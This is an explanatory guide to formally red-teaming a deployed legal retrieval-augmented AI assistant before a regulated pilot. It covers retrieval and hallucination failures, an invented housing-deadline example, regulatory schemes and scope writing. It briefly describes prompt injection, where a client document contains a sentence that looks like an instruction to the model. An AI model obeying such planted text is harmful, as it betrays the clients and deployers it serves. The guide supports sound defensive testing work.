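# Formal red-teaming of a deployed legal AI system before a regulated pilot: scope, independence and sign-off

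## What is tested, and what makes the test formal

Lawyers, advice services and members of the public use AI systems that answer legal questions from a store of statutes, cases and other documents, known as the corpus. These systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from the corpus and a language model writes an answer from them. A law firm, court or charity that wants to try such a system on real users under the supervision of a regulator or other public authority (a regulated pilot) needs to know beforehand how the system fails. One way to find out is to red-team it, which means telling a group to make the system fail in the ways an adversary, a careless user or bad luck would, and to report how it failed.

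A red-team exercise is formal when it has a written scope, a fixed system version, testers who have declared their interests, a record of every attempt, and rules, set before testing starts, for what will be decided from the results. The developer is whoever built the system, the deployer offers it to users in the pilot, and the tester carries out the exercise. The test covers the language model and everything else between a user's question and what the user ends up believing.

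### One question through the system

In an invented example, a tenants' charity runs a housing-law assistant, and a caseworker reads each answer before it goes to the tenant. The law in the example gives tenants 14 days to challenge an eviction notice. The limit was 28 days until a recent amendment, and one old leaflet in the corpus still gives the longer period. A tenant types, "Landlord gave me notice Monday, how long have I got to fight it?"

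Some errors may originate before anyone asks a question. To make documents searchable, the developer cuts them into short passages, or chunks, and a bad cut can separate a passage from the words needed to find it. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. It missed the passage with the answer because that passage said "the country" and the name was in a different chunk. Statutes contain many phrases like "the period in subsection (2)", which also depend on text that may be in another chunk.

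The query comes next. Many systems rewrite the user's words before searching, which can change the question. *The 3rd Place Solution of CCIR CUP 2025* (2025), which describes a legal chat system built for a competition, attributes 32 per cent of the system's errors to misread context at this step, 28 per cent to provisions the search did not find, and 40 per cent to the writing of the answer. These shares come from one system and probably do not carry over to others. Lay wording can also make retrieval worse. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 532 realistic questions about Canadian case law. Their basic search configurations always did better on questions phrased as a lawyer would phrase them than on questions in lay wording, like the tenant's above.

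Retrieval mostly works by similarity of text, but legal relevance often depends on something else. *Legal-DC* (2026) describes a search that returned passages containing the word "responsibility" and missed the clause that governed the question. The problem is worse with near-identical documents. In a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that over 95 per cent of the passages a standard system fetched came from the wrong agreement. (The measure counts every fetched passage, so the right one may still have been among them.) Date and jurisdiction matter as much as wording. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) shows a commercial research tool applying the "undue burden" standard from the US abortion case *Casey* after the Supreme Court had overruled it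 in *Dobbs*. The charity's old leaflet poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because it matches the tenant's question very well but is out of date.

A second model then usually reorders the fetched passages and passes on only the top few, so the system can find the right text and then drop it. Leung and colleagues asked their system which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. It fetched the passage recording the first defendant's eight-year sentence but ranked it below the cut-off, and answered that the other defendant, who had received four years, had the longer sentence. *LexPath* (2026) reports that a general-purpose ranking model may miss fine legal distinctions, especially when the query is short.

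Software then combines the developer's instructions, the remaining passages, the question and perhaps the earlier conversation into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. If the passages arrive without their dates, the model has little basis for choosing 14 days over 28. If a client's document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, and an attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

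At the generation step, the model can make errors even when it has been given the right law. Zhao and colleagues gave their models only passages from the correct cases, then examined 25 claims by the best-performing model that those passages did not support. About 58 per cent were hallucinations (invented or false statements), including misapplied legal tests and an answer that confused "shall not" with "may not". The rest were reasonable context or concluding remarks. A model may also answer when it should have declined. In one example from Leung and colleagues, a system was asked about a company's fundraising in a given month. The passages did not mention the subject, but the system replied that the company had raised nothing.

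The citation is a separate output from the answer and can be wrong even when the answer is right. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's AI tool attributed a statement to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. For some users, the citation matters most. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026), a study of Ontario tenancy law, uses citation of the correct Act, section and subsection as its main measure, on the ground that self-represented tenants and landlords need the governing provision more than fluent prose.

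The way a system displays its answers gets less attention than it deserves. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) recounts the case in which a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, even though the chatbot had linked to the accurate policy. Long answers can also make errors harder to spot. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the models' average answer lengths ranged from roughly 6,000 to 14,700 characters.

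The last component the red-team has to test is the caseworker's review. Deployers tend to rely on human review to make the system's other faults tolerable, but the little evidence on this is discouraging. Zhao and colleagues expected their legal experts to check retrieved documents faster than they had written reference answers from scratch. Writing had taken two to three hours for a batch of eight questions, or about 15 to 23 minutes each, while checking the documents from three retrieval methods took over an hour per question on average. This was not a controlled comparison, but a charity that allows its caseworker five minutes per answer should not assume that the caseworker will catch a wrong deadline.

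### Why testing the language model alone falls short

Testing the language model alone, or relying on its published scores, would miss the effect of retrieval, which Butler and Butler (2026) measured in *Legal RAG Bench*. They wrote 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each answerable from a known passage in a set of 4,876, and ran every combination of three retrieval models and two language models. They scored an answer as correct if it contained the substance of the reference answer. Depending on the retriever, correctness ranged from 73 to 93 per cent with GPT-5.2 and from 75 to 95 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaged over the retrievers, correctness differed by 1.6 percentage points between the two language models.

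These results call for some caution because Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the winning retriever, and they used that company's tokenizer to measure passage length when splitting the corpus. Zhao and colleagues found that the same retriever did slightly worse than its general-purpose rivals on Canadian cases. Butler and Butler also tested only two language models, which is a small sample from which to conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. The narrower claim that retrieval can change results a lot while the language model stays fixed seems well supported.

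Zhao and colleagues' own figures support it. They scored accuracy as the share of the system's claims that the expert's reference answer supported. Accuracy was between 58 and 63 per cent when the models received passages from the right cases, but between 42 and 49 per cent when they had to rely on what the system had retrieved. Part of that fall is an artefact, because a good answer based on different but relevant cases scores lower against a reference answer based on the original ones. Faithfulness, the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved passages support, fell by only about 2 to 5 points, so a test that measured only faithfulness would have shown almost no problem. The charity's assistant could likewise quote the old leaflet perfectly and still send the tenant to the tribunal two weeks late.

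Reuter and colleagues point out that the popular legal benchmarks LegalBench and LexGLUE test a model's own reasoning, so when someone uses them on a RAG system, it is hard to attribute a change in the score to retrieval. They also greatly reduced retrieval from the wrong document by attaching a summary of about 150 characters to every passage before indexing, a change outside the model that no test of the model alone would have suggested.

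Testing the whole system makes it difficult to tell where a wrong answer came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for this. If the system failed to fetch the needed passages, the error is a retrieval failure, even if the answer was faithful to what it did fetch. If the system fetched the passages but the answer departed from them, the error is a generation failure. If both look fine, a human should check whether the reference answer or the grader is wrong. On 600 simulated wrong answers with a planted cause, the rule assigned 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undetermined, and agreed with the planted cause 91 per cent of the time. Real failures are messier than planted ones, and in production the scores the rule uses would come from another model that also makes errors.

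Butler and Butler put the tests in the opposite order. They first ask whether the passages support the answer, and if not, they record a hallucination, whatever the retriever did. If the system invents a deadline because the retriever missed the statute, the error is a hallucination under their scheme and a retrieval failure under the other. The distinction matters because retrieval failures are fixed by whoever maintains the corpus and the search, and hallucinations by whoever maintains the model and its instructions. A formal red-team should choose which order to use before anyone sees the results.

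### What changes when the system is already in use

Most published tests run on a laboratory set-up with public documents, but a deployed legal system may have real client files in its corpus. A tester's question can bring up a real person's tenancy dispute, and a hostile document that the tester plants can appear in an answer to a real client if nobody has isolated the test environment. Past logs are the best available record of what users ask and where the system has already failed, but they are full of confidential material that users never offered for testing. Testers need permission to use both the client files and the logs, and a safe copy to work on.

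The configuration can also change. A developer may replace the language model, re-index the corpus, edit the instructions or adjust a filter, and any of these can change the answers even though the product's name stays the same. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), a law firm's account of testing its clients' AI products, reports that replacing a component used for summarising, retrieval or phrasing sometimes weakened content filters that everyone had assumed were independent of it. Data science teams often said a change had not touched the safeguards when testing showed that behaviour had shifted. The firm sells such tests and gives no counts, so this is testimony from an interested party, but it is plausible. It also takes little effort to record the exact version of every component, including the corpus, and test that configuration. For legal systems, the record should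 also contain the date of the law. The Ontario study's design constraints include a pinned consolidation date, meaning one fixed date for the text of the statute.

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War exercises in the United States, in which a "red" team played the Soviet side against a "blue" American one. Organisations later used such teams to test their own plans from an opponent's point of view, and computer security specialists adopted the practice for simulated break-ins. Developers of language models then used the word for attempts to draw out harmful or wrong output. Its meaning has widened along the way, and in a legal advice system the "opponent" is often an honest user with a badly phrased question.

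Several other kinds of evaluation overlap with a formal red-team, and people use the names loosely. The table shows usual practice, but individual exercises may differ. The "denominator" is the total number of attempts, whether or not they produced a failure.

| | Formal red-team | Ad hoc prompt testing | Benchmark | Penetration test | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Yes | No | Yes, a set of questions | Yes, agreed targets and limits | Yes, stated criteria |
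| Fixed version | Yes, including corpus and settings | No | Usually for the model, seldom for a deployed configuration | Seldom; the live system as it stands | A date or a period |
| Independent testers | Testers declare interests; outsiders where the stakes require it | Seldom | Varies; some makers sell a product they rank | Often an outside firm | Yes, in an external audit |
| Recorded denominator | Yes, every attempt | No | Yes | Seldom; one way in is enough | Where the auditor samples |
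| Severity scale | Yes | No | Seldom; errors count equally | Usually | Often |
| Retest | Yes, after repair | By chance | Possible, on the same questions | Usually | Sometimes, as a follow-up |
| Decision rule | Yes, set beforehand | No | No; it yields a score or a ranking | Seldom; the client decides | Yes, conformity with the criteria |

None of these substitutes for another. A penetration tester, who tries to break into the computer system, might find no way in while the invented assistant goes on giving tenants the wrong deadline. An auditor might confirm that the charity has a policy for withdrawing old leaflets without questioning the assistant. A benchmark on a closely related subject can also miss the fault. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes a set of yes-or-no questions on US state housing law, each with the statutes that support the answer. It is useful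 for choosing a retriever, but it cannot show how the charity's assistant handles a superseded leaflet.

The similar term "legal red teaming" causes confusion. It is the law firm DLA Piper's name for testing any generative AI system for legal liability. In the method that Blair and colleagues describe, lawyers list the areas of law that apply to a product, write prompts meant to draw out unlawful or risky answers, and score each response from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk). A second AI tool then produces many variants of the prompts that worked, a model trained on the lawyers' scores grades the replies, and the lawyers check a sample of the grades. The firm has applied the method to products including a virtual shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and doctors. DLA Piper's *Your AI Legal Red Teaming Resource Center* advertises the testing commercially as "Legal Red Teaming as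 a Service", and Bloomberg Law has reported on large law firms moving into this business.

In DLA Piper's phrase, "legal" describes the harm, chiefly a claim or penalty against the company that deploys the product, whereas in the red-teaming of legal AI it describes the system. Some failures involve both meanings. Blair and colleagues cite a New York City chatbot that said landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance, when city law forbids them to refuse on that ground. The answer was bad legal information and also created legal exposure. But if the invented charity has a watertight disclaimer, a wrong deadline may not make it liable and could still lose the tenant their home. A deployer who buys a test should check which of these harms the severity scale measures.

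### One failure, found two ways

Suppose, still in the invented example, that a caseworker asks the assistant about the deadline one afternoon and gets 28 days. She sends the developer a screenshot. The next morning the developer asks the same question, gets 14 days, and closes the matter. Both acted reasonably. The model may give different answers to the same words, or somebody may have re-indexed the corpus overnight. Nobody can tell from the screenshot which of these happened, or whether the wrong answer comes up once in five times or once in five thousand.

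A formal red-team would end with a record like this one, also invented:

- The testers used version 2.3 of the assistant, with the corpus as it stood on 1 September and the settings planned for the pilot.
- They asked 40 questions about the deadline in tenants' wording, each in a new session.
- Six of the 40 answers gave 28 days.
- They graded the fault a serious legal error, meaning a wrong or missing statement that could make a user lose a right, miss a deadline or mislead a court.
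- In five of the six, the old leaflet had outranked the amended section, which never reached the model. In the other one the model had the section and still wrote 28.
- The charity's corpus editor must withdraw the leaflet, the developer must deal with the remaining fault, and the testers will retest with fresh questions before the pilot.

Six failures in 40 is 15 per cent, with a wide margin of error at that sample size, but the charity can still act on the result. The developer can reproduce the failures, two named people each have a repair to make, and whoever decides on the pilot can compare the result with a limit the charity set in advance. Withdrawing the leaflet would probably fix five of the six failures, leaving one that only the developer can fix.

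The caseworker's afternoon of ad hoc prompt testing was useful. Such testing costs almost nothing and needs no permission beyond ordinary access, and people who know the work often find faults that no planner would have listed. Without her screenshot, the formal exercise might never have included 40 questions on that deadline. Similarly, the automated stage of DLA Piper's method starts from prompts that a lawyer has already found to work. This kind of exploration belongs before the formal plan, and to some extent alongside it.

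The explorer's findings should be left out of the count, though. Someone chose those questions because they broke the system, so including them would inflate the failure rate. If the developer has since patched those exact questions, including them would make the rate too low. Magesh and colleagues handled this well. They registered more than 200 test questions before evaluating the commercial research tools, and reported that the tools, as they were in 2024, hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Two of the most striking errors in their article, including the overruled abortion standard, came from trial questions they had asked before building the set. They printed both as illustrations and left them out of the results.

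## What regulators and professional rules ask before a pilot

Before a law firm, charity or court tries a legal AI system on real users, it has to find out who must agree to the pilot and what evidence they will expect. The term "sandbox" covers at least two kinds of scheme. In an advisory sandbox, regulators explain how existing rules apply to a product. In a testing sandbox, somebody examines the product technically. A licence or waiver changes what its holder may lawfully do. A court or public body running its own trial may need no outside permission, but it has to follow the rules for public bodies, and in the European Union it may face the strictest duties that apply to any legal AI system.

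### Advice without approval: the UK's AI Growth Lab

In June 2026 the UK government chose legal services as the first sector for its advisory AI Growth Lab. Four bodies take part: the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators in England and Wales; the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA); the Council for Licensed Conveyancers; and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles data protection.

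The lab offers applicants discussions with regulators and clarification of existing requirements, but no funding, according to the government's notice to applicants, *AI Growth Lab*. The notice also rules out a safe harbour (protection from enforcement for those who keep to agreed conditions) and letters of comfort (written signs that a regulator does not intend to act). The Ministry of Justice's announcement, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, adds that taking part is not approval, endorsement or authorisation. The ministry also told applicants that the lab "cannot change legislation or create exemptions from the law", according to Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications*. These terms are more modest than the government's publicity suggests. *Legal innovation to be supercharged by new AI growth project* describes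 "state-of-the-art testing environments" in which companies can try software securely.

The entry requirements are correspondingly light. Any organisation established in the UK, or with a branch there, could apply between 3 August and 27 September 2026 for one of about a dozen places on a programme of around nine months. The SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* lists public bodies and unregulated providers among suitable applicants, so a charity like the one in the invented example would have qualified. The ministry wanted an innovative product that raised a regulatory question and was developed enough for useful discussion, but not necessarily ready for the market. Neither the notice nor the announcement includes a request for test results, such as a failure rate.

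A deployer planning a red-team could still gain a lot from such a lab. The regulatory barriers the ministry has in mind include questions about client confidentiality, legal privilege, data protection and the use of client data, and a red-team on a deployed system raises all of these as soon as the testers ask for real files. The lab may also influence the rules. The Legal Services Board gives the example of a conveyancing firm that uses the sandbox to test a tool for spotting problems in property sales packs, and works on showing users why the tool flagged each item. After the testing, the board and the regulators it oversees will consider whether any rules need to change.

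The main risk is that outsiders will read too much into a place in the lab. An executive director of the ICO (2026) said the pilot would provide "assurance to the public that regulatory standards are met". That is hard to reconcile with terms that exclude endorsement and require no test. If the invented charity won a place and told tenants that regulators backed its assistant, tenants would have less reason to doubt the 28 days, even though the old leaflet would still be in the corpus.

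### Testing without a licence: Singapore's assurance sandbox

In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the deployer of a generative AI application works with a specialist tester, who examines the whole application, including its retrieval and filters. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the agency set up, opened the sandbox in 2025 after a pilot earlier that year. The scheme is partly an experiment in how to test, and Singapore wants the results to inform future testing standards.

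Completing a test does not give a firm regulatory approval. A Singapore law firm still has the same professional duties, and a foreign firm gains no standing with its own regulator. The evidence is nevertheless much closer to a formal red-team than anything the UK lab asks for, because someone other than the developer has tested the product and recorded the results. How close it is depends on which risks the deployer and tester chose. If they measured only the accuracy of summaries, prompt injection remains untested, so readers of the report should look for the list of risks before the scores.

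### Licences and waivers

An authority that grants a licence usually looks at the organisation more than the software. In 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims process in England and Wales. The SRA called it the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised. Before deciding, it sought reassurance that the firm had processes to check the quality of work, keep client information confidential and guard against conflicts of interest. It also checked how the firm was managing the risk of hallucination.

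The safeguards prevent the system from proposing case law, which the SRA regards as a high-risk area for language models, and from taking any step the client has not approved. The firm watches claims more closely during the launch phase. Named solicitors are accountable for every output, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA satisfied itself that an AI service could meet its rules, and it waived none of them.

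The SRA's published account does not describe how it checked. It gives no number of test questions or failure rate, and does not mention whether anyone tried to make the system break its limits. Such limits are good targets for a red-team because a tester can ask for a supporting case in fifty different ways and count how often the system supplies one. The SRA may have seen such results, but another applicant cannot tell from the announcement what standard of proof would satisfy it.

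Many services need no such authorisation. English law reserves certain activities, such as conducting litigation, to authorised people, but leaves general legal advice largely open. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reports that the government named four companies as examples of AI improving access to justice, three of them unregulated: the divorce service amicable (which is setting up a regulated firm), the employment service Valla, and Contend, whose assistant explains legal rights and helps people prepare documents. The fourth, Law Fairy, has SRA authorisation and combines AI tools with a rules-based engine, at first for immigration law. A tenant or employee can therefore get much the same kind of help from a provider that has not had to answer the SRA's questions as from one that has.

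In the United States, a company that gives legal advice without lawyers in charge risks breaking the rules against unauthorised practice of law. Utah offers a waiver through a sandbox, which its Supreme Court set up in 2020 under Standing Order No. 15. Approved organisations may offer legal services under non-lawyer ownership or through non-lawyers, including software. The court has since revised the programme, so an applicant needs the current order. Under the original design, applicants were sorted by risk and had to report data on their services so that the court's innovation office could look for three harms to consumers: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to exercise rights through ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of an unnecessary or unsuitable service.

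The first two harms are close to what counts as a serious legal error in this exercise, and a red team could use all three in its severity scale. But reports on services already delivered reveal a harm only after somebody has suffered it, and may miss it even then. A tenant who misses a deadline because of a chatbot may never learn that the chatbot gave the wrong date, and so will not complain. Testing beforehand can catch that fault, though monitoring is better at catching faults that no tester thought of.

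### Courts, public bodies and the EU AI Act

When a court tries out an AI research assistant for its own judges, no legal regulator has to license the trial. The court deploys the system and usually also decides whether the trial goes ahead. Other rules provide some oversight. In the UK, Rose notes, central government and some arm's-length bodies must publish information about their systems under the algorithmic transparency recording standard. This lets outsiders ask questions, but publishing a description is no substitute for testing the system.

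The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, goes much further. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count. The main entry for law covers systems intended to help judicial authorities, or those acting on their behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to concrete facts. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, which the recitals limit to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. It does not cover purely administrative help, such as anonymising judgments. The Act also exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, provided they do not profile people.

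The list does not include ordinary research in a law firm or a charity's advice to tenants. The classification depends on the intended use, so the same software can be high-risk in one use and not in another. Suppose, in the invented example, that the tribunal hearing eviction cases gives the charity's assistant to its judges to look up the law in pending cases. This use is probably high-risk. Because the tribunal would have changed the system's purpose, it could also become the "provider" under the Act and take on the duties that normally fall on the developer.

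Under Article 9, a provider's duties include testing a high-risk system before putting it on the market or into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and resilient against people who try to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes safeguards against poisoned data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A public body that deploys such a system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use.

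The Act provides two supervised routes for trying out a system before launch. In a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, the provider and a national authority agree a plan, and the authority gives guidance, supervises the work and may suspend it. The provider receives an exit report at the end, which it can use as evidence of compliance. A participant who follows the plan and the guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines but remains liable for damage to third parties. The UK lab expressly does not offer this protection from fines.

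The other route, under Article 60, is testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The text adopted in 2024 sets these conditions, among others:

- The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which must approve it, though silence for 30 days normally counts as approval.
- The provider registers the test, which may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more.
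- People who take part give informed consent, and those who are vulnerable get suitable protection.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

The last condition is awkward for legal advice because nobody can reverse a missed deadline, even though a caseworker can disregard a draft answer. Both routes are also meant for systems not yet on the market or in service, so a system already in use may qualify only as a new version or for a new purpose. The Act does not apply to laboratory testing before launch, so a red team working on an isolated copy needs no Article 60 plan. The plan becomes necessary when real litigants or judges start to use a high-risk system.

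The European Union changed the AI Act's dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the regulation, the change was needed partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including systems for judges, now apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

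Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to establish national sandboxes, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, so a deployer's own country may not have one to apply to yet. The law firm briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that there may also be a sandbox at EU level. The rules on real-world testing have not been delayed in the same way. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new provisions on real-world testing and sandbox access. A court planning a pilot for early 2027 should therefore assume that it needs an approved testing plan, even though most of the other high-risk duties are still months away.

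Under the transitional rule as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system already on the market before the duties start to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The rule gives operators a reason to record exactly what changed between versions, and a slight incentive to avoid calling any change significant.

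### Duties that no pilot suspends

Lawyers' professional duties still apply during a pilot. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026), published on 17 August, explains how existing rules apply to AI and creates no new ones. It followed 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. Under the notice, firms may choose their own tools and methods but are responsible for the results. Firms that fail to have proper regard to the notice risk disciplinary action.

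The first requirement is that solicitors provide a competent service, and they stay accountable for the work however they prepared it. A firm that gives a tenant the wrong deadline cannot shift responsibility to the developer. Firms must also have effective systems and controls for managing risk. Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026) reports that new provisions are on the way, so the SRA may soon add AI to its general description of a competent solicitor.

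The duty of confidentiality applies to the testing as well as to the pilot. The SRA expects firms to put client information into an AI system only with suitable contractual, technical and organisational safeguards. It also expects them to satisfy themselves that nobody unauthorised can access the information, that the provider does not train models on it without authority, and that the system keeps it no longer than necessary. It warns that paid tools, like free ones, can fall short. It cites a 2026 case in which the Upper Tribunal treated putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT as placing them in the public domain, and adds that legal privilege, the client's right to keep legal advice secret, may then be permanently lost. A tester who pastes real client questions into an outside chatbot to generate variants could therefore disclose confidential information and put privilege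 at risk.

Solicitors remain accountable for work done through the people they supervise. The SRA sets no minimum time for reviewing an AI answer, but a firm that relies on human review should be able to show that its reviewers catch errors. A red team can measure this by giving them answers known to be wrong.

Most of the public failures have involved candour to the court. In the 2025 *Ayinde* judgment, which dealt with false citations in two cases, the High Court held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their professional work (quoted in Mondaq's *Ayinde v Haringey*). The SRA wants solicitors to be assured that every authority they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and supports the argument. Checking that a case exists is therefore not enough. Magesh and colleagues got a commercial tool to produce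 an overruled abortion standard that came from a real case with a real citation. A red team testing a system that lawyers will use in court has to look for genuine authorities that are no longer good law, as well as invented ones.

The American Bar Association gave lawyers similar guidance in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state sets and enforces its own rules, but most of those rules follow the association's model. It asks lawyers to understand reasonably well what their particular tool can and cannot do, and to supervise its use by colleagues and staff. Before a lawyer enters a client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, the client must give informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers must also check citations and correct any false statement they have made to a court.

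The opinion is more flexible than *Ayinde* about checking, because how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate against the originals need not reread every contract in the full set. A sound test can therefore save work later, but only for that task and, on any sensible reading, for the version tested. It would be rash to rely on such a test for legal citations in a court document, since both bodies expect the lawyer to check each one.

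All these duties bind lawyers and, in the SRA's case, the firms it regulates. If the invented charity operated in England and employed a solicitor to supervise its caseworkers, they would bind that solicitor. If it employed no solicitor, the warning notice might not apply to it, although data protection law and negligence law could.

### Where adversarial testing is compulsory

The table covers adversarial testing, which here means any red-teaming, formal or informal. "Useful evidence" means the rule requires proof of something such a test could help show.

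| Rule or scheme | Adversarial testing | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Required | Article 55 obliges the provider of the model to conduct and document it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Useful evidence, perhaps required in effect | Testing and resilience to attack are compulsory; the method is open |
| EU sandbox or real-world test | Useful evidence | The agreed or approved plan may include it |
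| Singapore's assurance sandbox | Useful evidence | Testing is the purpose, but the scheme is voluntary and the parties choose the risks |
| SRA authorisation, as for Garfield.Law | Useful evidence | The SRA checked how the firm managed hallucination; its method is unpublished |
| SRA conduct rules and warning notice | Useful evidence | Firms must control risk and be able to justify their decisions |
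| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Useful evidence | An earlier accuracy test can reduce later checking |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Silent | Applicants need a regulatory question, not a test result |
| Utah's legal sandbox, as designed in 2020 | Silent | The court's office looks at harm once services are running |

The only clear requirement applies to the companies that make the largest language models, and not normally to developers who build legal tools on those models.

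The entry for high-risk systems is debatable. A provider would probably struggle to show that a system is resilient to manipulated inputs without trying some. But Article 15 does not prescribe that method, and the EU describes the technical standards that would settle the point as delayed. A court buying a system now would do better to write adversarial testing into the contract than to wait for the standards.

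For most law firms and charities, a formal red-team is optional. The best regulatory reason to do one is the SRA rule that solicitors must be able to justify their decisions and actions. Mondaq's *SRA AI Warning Notice* notes that a firm may have to explain what checks, training and supervision it had in place before something went wrong. Legal Futures' opinion piece *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) predicts closer scrutiny of whether firms can show that they controlled their systems. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, recommends thorough due diligence before a firm buys or uses an AI system, according to Mondaq's *AI And In-house Legal Practice*. A dated record of what the testers tried, and on which version, would do much to meet all these expectations.

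Such a record can also count against the organisation that commissioned it. Once the invented charity has a report showing six wrong deadlines in 40 answers, it can no longer claim that it did not know about them, and a tenant's lawyer may later ask what it did about them. Declining to test, as some organisations will for this reason, leaves the fault in place, and the SRA's duty to manage risk applies whether or not the organisation has found it. It is more sensible to decide who will act on the findings, and with what budget, before testing starts.

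## Writing the scope

A scope document records what the testers will attack, which version of the system they will test, and what the deployer will decide from the results. Penetration testers have long worked from one. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* distinguishes the scope, which defines what to test, from the rules of engagement, which define how to test it. It warns that testers who neglect pre-engagement work risk a job that keeps growing, dissatisfied customers and even legal trouble.

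AI red-teaming has no settled standard. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC began a joint specification for it in April 2025, which the German standards institute DIN lists as under way on its page *Artificial intelligence*. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, which vary widely. Some instructions do not state what counts as harmful, while others give criteria for every category of harm, and the time allowed ranges from thirty minutes to two weeks. A deployer who orders "a red-team" without specifying anything more could receive almost any of these.

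The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is much more thorough. It covers AI systems in general and mostly takes an attacker's point of view, so a legal deployer has to add more about honest users who word their questions badly.

### The decision

The scope starts with the decision that the test will inform. In the invented example, the charity's director has to decide whether to start a supervised pilot of its housing-law assistant. The pilot would run for 12 weeks with 400 tenants, who would ask about 4,000 questions. At present a caseworker reads the assistant's answers, but during the pilot a solicitor would review each one before the tenant saw it.

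This workload could leave the solicitor too little time to check each answer. Four thousand questions in 12 weeks is about 333 a week, and at five minutes an answer she would spend nearly 28 hours a week on review. If she had only 15 hours, she would have less than three minutes per answer. The charity therefore makes five minutes per answer a condition of the pilot, and the testers can assess her review at that speed.

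### The system boundary

The boundary separates what the testers may attack from what they must leave alone. The charity's scope includes the language model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the retriever, the corpus, the filters on questions and answers, the web page where tenants type, and the solicitor's review. The corpus holds the law, the charity's leaflets, and the letters and notices that tenants upload, so one client's material could reach another client.

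Many red-teaming exercises test only the model, a practice that *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) both criticise. A court project in Alaska illustrates the problem. According to Thomson Reuters, its assistant, AVA, uses retrieval to help people without lawyers through probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. In an NBC News report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a member of the project team recalled that hallucinations were a problem "regardless of the model", although the chatbot was supposed to use only its own knowledge base.

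Microsoft recommends testing both the model with its safety system, through an API, and the application, through its user interface. A deployer with little money should start with the user interface, because testers who use only the API may record a correct answer with a clear warning when the page on a tenant's phone cuts the warning off.

The Japanese guide calls for identifying whether each component is a commercial service, open-source software or built in-house, because this determines how closely testers can examine it. They can usually only send questions to a commercial language model and read its answers, but they can inspect the code of the charity's own retriever line by line.

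### The frozen version

The testers need a fixed target. In the invented example, the scope fixes:

- version 2.3 of the assistant, with its system prompt, filters and web page
- the exact dated release of the language model
- the corpus as it stood on 1 September, old leaflets included
- the retrieval settings, such as how many passages reach the model
- the law in force on 1 September, which the testers will use to grade answers
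- the solicitor's review instructions and her five minutes per answer

Even a frozen version can give different answers to the same question. The Japanese guide therefore recommends deciding beforehand how many times to repeat each attack and what counts as success.

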